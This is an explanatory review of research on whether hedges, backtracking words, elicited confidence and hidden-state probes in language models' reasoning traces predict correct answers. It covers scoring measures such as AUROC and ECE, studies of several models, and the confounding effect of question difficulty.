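# Expressed confidence and doubt in reasoning traces as signals of whether the final answer is correct

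## What the signals are and how they are scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long *reasoning trace*, which many papers call the chain of thought, before it gives its answer. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, drops it and checks its calculations. The trace is also full of phrases such as "maybe", "wait" and "I'm confident". Such phrases would be decent evidence about whether to trust an answer if a person used them. Researchers have tried to find out whether the same is true of models by counting the phrases, deleting them, and comparing them with measurements of the model's internal activity.

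A language model generates a reasoning trace the same way it generates an answer, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. The trace can affect the answer because it comes first. In gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download, one marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens the final answer. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that a parser then routes the analysis text into a separate stream.

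### Why training does not check the doubt

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer $a$ with the reference answer $a^*$, and the attempt earns

$$R = 1 \text{ if } a = a^*, \quad R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The training algorithm then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above the average for that question, and less likely if it scored below. $R$ does not depend on the confidence or doubt expressed in the trace. An attempt containing "I'm certain it's 47" and one containing "maybe 47, not sure" both score 1 if 47 is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers can add terms for format or length, but those don't score expressed doubt either.

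Stated doubt might still track error. Models first learn from human writing, where "maybe" tends to appear with less reliable claims, and later training may preserve that habit. A "wait" that leads to a useful recheck also raises the chance of reward, so training could reinforce it. But training could reinforce a "wait" before every recheck, needed or not, in much the same way, so this reward would produce accurate doubt only as a by-product, if at all.

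Some models learned to express doubt by imitating another model. R1-Distill-Qwen, for instance, was trained on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1, so it learned to reproduce that model's use of "maybe", whether or not it had the same grounds for doubt.

### Four signals in one trace

Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. Here is an invented trace (all the readings from it below are invented too):

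> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53. Wait, 15 is on both lists. I counted the multiples of 15 twice, and there are maybe six of them. That gives 53 − 6 = 47. Let me verify: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. That makes six, so the answer is 47.

The word "maybe", which the model wrote without being prompted to, is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that expresses doubt about a claim. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models often write hedges, while ordinary chat models rarely do. Readers can easily miss which claim a hedge applies to. Here it applies to the number of multiples of 15, an intermediate quantity that the model correctly guessed was six, and not to 47.

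"Wait" is a *backtracking word*, one that opens a reconsideration, as "But" and "Hmm" often do. It doesn't always express doubt, and in this trace it only introduces a fact that shows 53 cannot be right. "Let me verify" is a *verification marker*, a phrase that announces a check. A researcher could count one, two or three expressions of doubt in this trace, depending on which of these words and phrases are on the list.

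*Elicited confidence*, which the literature also calls verbalized confidence, is the rating a model gives when asked after its answer how sure it is, such as "0.95". Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten classes, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The rating depends on how the question is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked small Qwen2.5 models for both a rating from 0 to 100 and one of five verbal labels, and the two barely correlated (0.126, where 1 is full agreement). Models also don't always reason about their confidence on their own. Yoon and colleagues had to force that step in three of their six reasoning models.

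The remaining signal is the probability the model computes for every possible next token at each step. If a researcher cuts the trace after "so the answer is 53" and makes the model answer, "53" might get probability 0.6 and "47" might get 0.3. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a particular string, which is related to whether the string is correct but is not the same thing.

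The network computes those probabilities from its *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that it produces at every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates some property from a hidden state, here usually whether the answer is correct or what it will be. In the invented trace, a probe for correctness might output 0.3 at the unhedged "so the answer is 53" and 0.85 at the hedged "maybe six of them". Only a comparison on real traces can show whether such mismatches between wording and probe score are common.

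What a probe measures depends on its training label. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether repeated samples of an answer would disagree, so a high reading predicts disagreement rather than error.

Sometimes a single direction in the hidden states separates high confidence from low. If $h$ is the hidden state and $d$ is this *latent confidence direction*, the product $h \cdot d$ is larger when confidence is high. Researchers can also add a multiple of $d$ to the hidden state while the model is writing, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, to see whether its words or its answer change.

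Another common estimate of confidence is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question many times. This rate describes the whole set of attempts, so it cannot show where doubt arose in a single trace.

### What a signal might predict

A phrase expressing doubt could predict that the final answer is wrong, that the model is about to change its answer, or that it will decline to answer. Any test of whether doubt is informative has to specify which outcome is being predicted, because these outcomes coincide less often than one might expect.

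*Correctness* is the simple one: does the final answer match the reference?

An *answer switch* is a change in the candidate answer between two points of a trace. Researchers can find switches by looking for *answer proposals*, which are sentences that state a candidate at which the model could plausibly stop. The proposals in the invented trace are 53, 47 and 47 again, so it has one switch, from wrong to right. Other switches go from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. A word that appeared at every switch and nowhere else could therefore still be useless for predicting whether the final answer is right.

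The other method is *forced answering*, in which researchers cut the trace at some point, make the model answer immediately, and record its answer. The two methods can disagree. If the trace is cut just after "15 is on both lists", the model might already answer 47, two sentences before it writes that number. Forced answering will therefore place *commitment*, the point after which the answer no longer changes, earlier than reading proposals will. A claim that the model had already committed is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

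Confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. Yoon and colleagues show a trace about ancient Athens in which the model answers "Cleisthenes" every time it is forced to answer, but its elicited confidence falls when an alternative comes up and recovers when the model rejects that alternative.

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the question has no answer. It would have been the right response to the question above if the upper limit of 100 had been left out. Abstention depends on incentives as well as on confidence. Ghosh and colleagues offered their models +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. With probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. A model with a stated confidence of 0.9 should therefore always answer, but these models passed in about 27% of the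 cases where they gave a rating of 90 or more. So we can't infer a model's willingness to answer from its stated confidence, at least for models of that size.

### Scoring a signal

Most studies use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take a random correct answer and a random wrong one. The AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

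$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so the measure works for a count of hedges as well as for a probability, as long as the count's sign is flipped so that fewer hedges means a higher score. The value also depends on which answers are pooled. If hard questions bring both more hedges and more errors, a hedge count can predict correctness well across questions and still fail to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

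*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed accuracy. Of all the answers with confidence 0.7, about 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence, and weight the gaps by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

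A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, and the value depends somewhat on the number of bins. ECE can't be computed from a raw count of hedges until a fitted rule converts the count into a probability.

*Accuracy at a given coverage* is the percentage of correct answers among those with the highest scores, say the top half. This measure is closest to what a user of the model cares about.

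To see how far these measures can diverge, take ten answers, five of them right, and two scores for the same ten:

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | right | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.92 |
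| 10 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.91 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated. Three of the five answers at 0.6 are right, as are two of the five at 0.4, so both gaps and the ECE are zero. But it ranks answers badly. Of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 9 and ties in 12, which gives an AUROC of (9 + 12/2)/25 = 0.60. Keeping the top half yields three right answers out of five, only slightly better than the five out of ten from keeping everything.

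Score B ranks the answers very well. Only one pair is in the wrong order (answer 6 scores lower than answer 5), so the AUROC is 24/25 = 0.96, and the top half contains four right answers out of five. But all ten scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average confidence is 0.947 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is very poor, at 0.447.

A's fault is more serious than B's. A researcher can correct for B's fault by learning, on other questions, that 0.97 from this model means "almost surely right" and 0.92 means "probably wrong". The same method can't fix A, because A gives 0.6 to right and wrong answers alike. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of A's fault. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.037 against 0.070), but it was only about half as good at sorting answers into more and less reliable groups, because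 its values clustered near the overall share of correct answers.

A high AUROC can also be misleading. In some of Yoon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, ordinary chat models used almost only two confidence values, 95% when their own result was among the options and 85% when it was not. This raised the AUROC because a result missing from the options had to be wrong.

Some papers also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalizes both faults. Lower is better. Score A gets 0.24 and score B gets 0.43, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the stated confidence is $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore encourage a model to state its confidence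 accurately, which the reward for correct answers does not do.

### Whose traces anyone can read

All of this assumes that the researcher has the trace, which most of the big commercial developers withhold. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. OpenAI also offers summaries on request for its hosted reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and withholds the raw tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series output only "thought summaries", although customers pay for the full text. xAI encrypts the reasoning content of its Grok models, according to its *Model Capabilities*, and current Grok models expose only a summary, according to the documentation of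 Strands Agents, a third-party toolkit.

These policies change, so the model version a study used matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

Some models expose the trace itself, including DeepSeek's V4 models, which return it in a separate field documented in the company's *Thinking Mode*. The gpt-oss models also give access to the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this text as meant for analysis and safety research, and warns developers not to show it to end users. The six reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested, including QwQ and Qwen3, are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

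A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace because it can leave out expressions of doubt. Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but a "maybe" is not a key idea. A fair summary of the invented trace could be "Counted the multiples of 3 and of 5, then subtracted the overlap to get 47." This omits the hedge, the "Wait" and the abandoned 53. Any word of doubt in a summary might also come from the summarizing model.

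If a commercial interface returns the full text of a trace, researchers can count words in it, but they need the model's weights to read or alter hidden states. To cut a trace and continue it, they need control over what the model has written so far, which is simplest to get on their own machines. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, often with 32 billion parameters or fewer. For the most part, only the developers of the largest closed models can check whether the findings also apply to those models.

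## Counting words of doubt across many questions

An easy way to test whether expressed doubt signals a wrong answer is to count the doubtful words in thousands of traces and compare those counts with whether the answers were right. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken et al., 2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025 whose full traces were available.

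The researchers chose one benchmark that the models handled fairly well and one that they mostly failed. Both models got about 70% right on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems. Both got about 9% right on the 2,088 open-ended questions that the researchers kept from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects.

### Which words go with errors

For each word $w$, the researchers calculated a relative accuracy:

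$$\text{relative accuracy}(w) = \frac{\text{accuracy of the traces that contain } w}{\text{accuracy of all traces}}$$

A value of 1 means that traces with the word did no better or worse than average. Averaged over the four combinations of model and benchmark, the values were lowest for "complexity" (0.59), "guess" (0.67), "stuck" (0.70) and "hard" (0.72). Ordinary hedges had values closer to 1, with 0.77 for "likely" and "probably", 0.80 for "possibly" and 0.91 for "could".

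The models differed widely around these averages. On Omni-MATH, "guess" had a relative accuracy of 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1 but 0.80 for Claude. So when "guess" appeared in a trace, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 30% of the time and Claude about 55%. The values for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain, because the models gave so few right answers.

Many of the words on the list don't express doubt. "Involve" (0.74), "come" (0.76) and "position" (0.79) have lower values than "possibly", perhaps because they tend to appear in the kinds of problems that the models are bad at. Even "be" and "an" fall slightly below 1 in all four combinations, probably because longer traces contain more different words and, on Omni-MATH, are more likely to end in a wrong answer.

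More than 100 words were associated with lower accuracy in all four combinations, but "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "wait" were not among them. This is probably because a trace of several thousand words nearly always contains a "maybe" or a "wait", so finding one barely helps predict whether the answer is correct.

How often a model hedged only weakly predicted whether its answer was correct. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained at least one expression from a fixed list of hedges. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between this share and correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure was not clearly different from zero. The strongest of these correlations, −0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

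The list itself may be part of the problem. It includes "would", "should" and "basically" but not "maybe", so "this would give 47" counts as a hedge and "maybe 47" does not.

The researchers also measured sentiment by having OpenAI's o3-mini rate the most positive and the most negative emotion in each trace and note which came first. The sentiment shift is the difference between the two ratings, positive if the tone improved and negative if it got worse. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest at a shift of about +0.1, meaning the tone improved only slightly. On Humanity's Last Exam, there was no pattern. Claude's traces tended to become more positive and DeepSeek-R1's more negative, although the two models were about equally accurate, so the shift partly reflects each model's style.

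Adding sentiment and the hedging rate did not significantly improve Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' classifier, which predicted correctness from 25 of the words that had low relative accuracy. This result gives little support to their description of sentiment as a weaker but complementary signal.

A very crude rule worked better. It calls an answer wrong if any of the five worst words appears in the trace. On a test set from Omni-MATH with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the rule flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with only 0.065 and 0.085 for the models' elicited confidence.

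That comparison is unfair to elicited confidence. The researchers turned each stated confidence into a verdict by flipping a weighted coin, so an answer with 95% confidence had a 95% chance of counting as "right". Because the models usually stated high confidence, 482 of the 517 wrong answers in the Omni-MATH test counted as right. A cut-off fitted to each model might have done much better, as it would for score B in the ten-answer example above. The five words also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked them for the low accuracy of answers where they appeared on these same two benchmarks.

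Words of confidence were far less useful than words of doubt for predicting accuracy. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four combinations, and the researchers attributed that to chance.

### Setting hedges against checks

A fixed word list can miss doubt because models differ in the words they use for it. It also counts a doubt that the model goes on to check the same as one it leaves open, though the checked doubt should worry a reader less. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) presents a score designed to address both problems.

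They first asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when uncertain (hedges) and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer (verification markers). They kept a word if it appeared in at least three of a model's five lists, for at least three of the four models. Then they converted the remaining words into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings), removed outliers, and kept the ten words closest to the centre of each group. The hedges include "possibly", "maybe", "perhaps" and, less obviously, "reportedly". The verification markers include "check", "recheck" and "prove".

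These are only seed words, and the next step extends them for each model separately. It uses 90 of the model's traces, and nobody has to know whether their answers were right. A program collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of the 90 traces. For each phrase $g$ it computes

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}}),$$

where $c_{\text{verify}}$ and $c_{\text{hedge}}$ are the centres of the two seed groups and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. A phrase goes on the model's list of verification markers if $\Delta$ is far enough above zero and on its list of hedges if $\Delta$ is far enough below. The program discards everything in between.

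The *hedge-to-verify ratio* of a trace $T$ then follows from two counts, $h$ for hedges and $v$ for verification markers:

$$\text{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T) + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Take the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 from earlier. It has one hedge ("maybe") and one verification marker ("verify"), so its ratio is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Now compare it with another invented trace for the same question:

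> Maybe 53. But some numbers are on both lists, perhaps six of them, so it's probably 47.

The second trace has three hedges and no verification markers, so its ratio is 3/(0 + 1) = 3. Both traces end with the right answer, but the second looks six times as doubtful by this measure.

The ratio cannot flag a wrong answer when the trace contains no hedges. A trace that read only "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53" would have a ratio of 0, the most reassuring value possible, but its answer would be wrong. Verification markers don't help here, because without hedges the ratio is 0 whether or not the model checked its work.

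The last step adds elicited confidence $V$, which the prompt asks the model to state as a percentage after its answer. The two numbers are on different scales, so Pandey and colleagues first standardize each one. They subtract the average for that model and benchmark and divide by the standard deviation, an operation written $z$:

$$s = z(-\text{HVR}) + z(V)$$

Suppose the ratios average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and elicited confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model states 0.95 after both invented traces, the first trace scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and the second scores −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5.

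Pandey and colleagues tested the method on seven models and three benchmarks, for a total of 21 runs and 5,455 answers. The benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning puzzles), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions with ten options from many subjects). Overall, the models got about 80% of the answers right. In the 25.4% of traces without hedges, they got 96.1% right.

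| Model | Text available | Traces without a hedge | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

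The accuracy is similar across models except for Gemini's, which is based on only seven traces. The share of traces without a hedge varies widely, so a rule of trusting only hedge-free traces would accept about half of the answers from Claude or Grok and almost none from Qwen3 4B.

When used to rank all the answers, the ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.751, barely above the 0.745 of elicited confidence, while the combined score reached 0.790. The better signal depended on the model. Elicited confidence did better on all three benchmarks for Claude, Grok and both gpt-oss models, and the ratio did better on all three for Qwen3 4B and Gemini. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the AUROC for Qwen3 4B was 0.812 with the ratio and 0.633 with elicited confidence, while for Claude it was 0.686 with the ratio and 0.807 with elicited confidence. Combining the two signals probably helps because they fail on different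 models. But this isn't clearly the best combination, because trace length plus elicited confidence reached 0.775, and the difference from 0.790 was not statistically significant.

### How far to trust the 96%

The 96.1% accuracy figure covers only answers whose traces contained no hedges. If about 80% of all the answers were right, then about 75% of those with hedges in the trace must have been right too. So a hedge somewhere in the trace is a poor reason to reject an answer.

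The full procedure that Pandey and colleagues recommend accepts every answer whose trace contains no hedges (except from Gemini, which produced too few such traces), then accepts the remaining answers whose combined score is above average. It accepted 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right. By the same arithmetic, nearly 60% of the answers it set aside were also right.

The researchers also report a corrected accuracy of 99.4% for hedge-free traces, which deserves less weight than the raw 96.1%. One annotator reviewed the 54 hedge-free traces marked wrong and judged that 30 came from faulty grading, 16 from ambiguous questions and only 8 from real mistakes. In one of the 30, the model had answered "period" where the answer key had "row number on periodic table". Such cases are individually convincing, but nobody re-examined the 1,330 hedge-free traces marked right, so the correction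 could only raise the accuracy. The traces with hedges were not corrected either, and some of their apparent errors presumably came from the same faulty answer keys. The fair comparison is between the raw figures, 96.1% for hedge-free traces and about 75% for traces with hedges. Pandey and colleagues treat the raw figure as their main result.

The type of question is a more serious limit. Pandey and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as multiple choice, although a few of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks ask for a whole number, a sorted list of words or a string of missing brackets. With multiple choice, a model can hedge and still guess the right option, which raises the accuracy of hedged traces. A model may also stop hedging when it finds its result among the options, a check that an open question would not provide. Three of the eight real mistakes in hedge-free traces came from the bracket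 task, one of the few without options. That is too few to prove anything, but it gives some reason to doubt that the rule would work on code or long written answers.

About 60% of the hedge-free "traces" were summaries from Claude, Grok and Gemini. Summaries had no hedges 35.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% for full traces, as one would expect if summaries drop hedges. But the result holds without the summaries. The four models with full traces produced 546 hedge-free traces, and about 96% of those answers were also right.

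The word lists also involve some judgement, despite being described as needing "no manual curation". The researchers set the cut-offs for $\Delta$ separately for each model after inspecting the values. When they scaled all the cut-offs together, from half to one and a half times the chosen values, the AUROC varied by 12.6 percentage points for the ratio but only 2.5 for the combined score. Using the ratio alone on a new model will therefore probably require some time spent on the list.

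### Denser markers in wrong responses

Other researchers have found an effect in the same direction using different word lists. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, sampled 100 responses to each question from smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" separately from what they call thinking markers ("however", "wait", "alternatively", "hmm"), and divided each count by the length of the response. Across all questions with both right and wrong responses, both rates were higher on average in the wrong responses than in the right responses to the same question.

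They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the markers, and reported F1 scores of 0.75 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.86 for one with 14 billion. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. It depends heavily on how many answers are right, so it can be high even if the markers are uninformative. A classifier that called every answer right would score 0.75 if 60% of the answers were right, and 0.86 if 76% were.

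*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a more careful estimate, from a regression that controls for trace length, model and question. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong attempts contained 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of tasks, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but too uncertain to rule out zero or a negative difference.

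Where doubt appears in a trace may matter as well as how much there is. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for some evidence. Around the midpoint, wrong traces showed more uncertainty and backtracking than right ones. Unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, so they are an earlier sign of error than hedges.

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because researchers define hedges differently. *Know When to Stop* (2026), for example, counts phrases such as "wait, no" and "let me reconsider" as hedging, whereas this report counts them as backtracking.

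### Doubt about a particular claim

All of these counts cover the whole trace, so a model that is unsure only of a date can still get a high count. *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) looks at individual claims instead. Xu had smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, write biographies. Another language model discarded the sentences in their traces that only planned the answer and labelled the rest as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. A program then split the biographies into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, and a language model matched each fact to the sentences in the trace that supported it.

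Facts that a model stated with high certainty in its trace were more likely to appear in the biography. Certainty also matched correctness "to some degree", but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and gives no figures, so the strength of the relationship is unknown.

In one of her further tests, a small classifier judged facts most accurately when it saw each fact together with its supporting sentences from the trace, so those sentences contained some useful information. But in another, where the original models judged their own facts, they were easier to mislead when they saw the full trace than when they saw only the fact.

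### Words that predict confidence instead of correctness

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) mainly used phrases in the trace to predict the probability that the model gives to its own answer, rather than whether the answer is right. Using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, they added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They then fitted a regression that predicts this probability from the phrases of one to five words in the trace, and a separate regression that predicts correctness.

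For the version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with *higher* probability, and phrases about checking, such as "double check" and "make mistake", with lower probability. Many of the phrases with the largest weights for probability had almost no weight for correctness. For example, "looking options" (the regression skips words such as "at" and "the") had a weight of 1.62 for probability and 0.00 for correctness.

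This result need not contradict the studies in which hedges went with errors, because the probability at the end of the trace predicted correctness only about as well as chance in this model (AUROC 0.502). The type of question may partly explain why "maybe" raised the probability. Words such as "option" also had large positive weights, while "subtract" had a negative one, so the regression may partly separate questions where the model compares options from questions where it calculates.

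Ozaki and colleagues also argue that the phrases cause overconfidence. To test this, they told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high probability. Calibration error in the distilled Qwen model fell from 0.334 to 0.318. But the error also fell, to 0.312, when they gave the model those phrases to use, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. In the version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, accuracy dropped from 62% to 25% when the model was told to avoid the phrases, although they report that avoiding them doesn't harm performance.

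### Hedges in the visible answer

Most users see only the answer, not the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedges in the answer are useful. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key piece of information. They switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. Human raters then coded how much doubt each answer expressed.

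The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference is real, but about three-quarters of the errors were unhedged, and hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When missing information forced a model to guess what the question was about, it hedged 27.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 22.3% on complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

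A model's explanation may be more informative than its answer alone. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the reasons models gave when classifying classroom discourse and found that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in incorrect responses.

Nobody should read the gap between an AUROC of 0.56 for answers and 0.75 for traces as a clean comparison, because the models, the questions and the methods of counting all differ. The error rates are more interesting. Some of the figures below follow by arithmetic from the published ones:

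| Text | Share with a hedge | Errors overall | Errors with a hedge | Errors without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces (Pandey and colleagues) | 75% | about 20% | about 25% | 4% |
| Visible answers (Sadi and colleagues) | about 17% | about 44% | 64% | 40% |

In reasoning traces, the absence of hedges is a stronger signal than their presence. Traces without hedges have a fifth of the average error rate, while traces with a hedge have an error rate only slightly above average. In visible answers, the presence of a hedge is the stronger signal. The error rate is 20 points above average for answers with a hedge and about 4 points below average for answers without one.

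Much of this is arithmetic. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for texts with and without hedges, so the smaller group has to lie further from it. Among traces the smaller group is those without a hedge, and among visible answers it is those with one. The same reasoning explains how Vanhoyweghen and colleagues could find that errors were easier to predict than right answers, because they looked for particular words such as "guess" and "stuck", which are presumably much rarer than hedges in general. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee any gap between the groups, though, or that hedge-free traces will be right as often as 96% of the time.

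There is also some evidence that whether a trace expresses any doubt matters more than how much it expresses. The hedge-to-verify ratio had an AUROC of 0.751 over all traces but 0.698 among traces with at least one hedge, where elicited confidence reached 0.718. So the absence of doubt in a trace may well be more informative than its presence. But models might write traces without hedges because the question is easy.

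## Comparing traces of the same question and models at different stages of training

Differences in difficulty alone can make hedge-free traces look much more reliable than hedged ones. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and hedges on 10% of them. It gets 40% of the hard ones right and hedges on 80% of them. Within each group, hedging has nothing to do with whether the answer is right:

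| Questions | Hedged traces | Right answers among them | Unhedged traces | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 90 | 41 (46%) | 110 | 89 (81%) |

Across all 200 questions, hedged traces are right 46% of the time and unhedged ones 81%. The absence of a hedge predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 overall, but exactly 0.5 within each group.

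Hedges that reflected only a question's difficulty would still help someone who has one answer per question and can't tell which questions are hard. To find out whether real hedges reflect more than difficulty, researchers have to compare several traces of the same question.

### Eight attempts at each question

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared traces of the same question after a much larger comparison across questions. The larger one covered 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and some of the models also take images as input. Eight were reasoning models ("thinking models" in the paper). The other seven were mostly instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces. The models answered questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled the 15,282 traces for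 nine behaviors. One of these is "uncertainty acknowledgment", meaning expressions of doubt, ambiguity or confusion.

For each behavior $b$, they calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

In the invented example, the Lift of hedging is 46% − 81%, or −35 percentage points.

Thinking models acknowledged uncertainty about 3 to 7 times as often as the comparison models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, thinking models did so in 43.5% of traces and the comparison models in 8.1%. Longer traces explain only part of this gap. When Nyandwi and colleagues sorted the language models' traces into five groups by word count, thinking models still expressed more doubt in every group except the shortest.

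This extra doubt was associated with slightly worse answers. Among text-only models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for other traces, a Lift of −13.9 points. Among models that take images, the Lift was −16.1 points.

Although mixing questions can exaggerate the link between doubt and error, pooling different models can hide some of it. For the text models, the Lift was −14.5 points among the thinking models alone and −24.4 among the comparison models alone, and the pooled value is closer to zero than either. This is because most of the doubtful traces came from thinking models. The published rates imply that doubtful traces from thinking models were right about 54% of the time, while the few from comparison models were right only about 39% of the time.

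Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces of the same question by having two versions of Qwen3-4B, one thinking and one instruct, answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. For every problem with both doubtful and doubt-free traces, they subtracted the accuracy of the doubt-free traces from that of the doubtful ones, then averaged the differences. For example, if four of five doubtful traces and two of three doubt-free traces are right, that problem's difference is 0.80 − 0.67 = +0.13.

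The average was +0.006 for the thinking model (95% confidence interval −0.021 to +0.034) and −0.094 for the instruct model (−0.168 to −0.028). Doubt in a trace was therefore a weak sign that an attempt was wrong for the instruct model, but it did not indicate which attempts were right for the thinking model. In a similar test with images, neither version showed a clear effect.

The table gives the results for four of the nine behaviors, in percentage points:

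| Behavior | Lift across questions, all text models | Same question, thinking model | Same question, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

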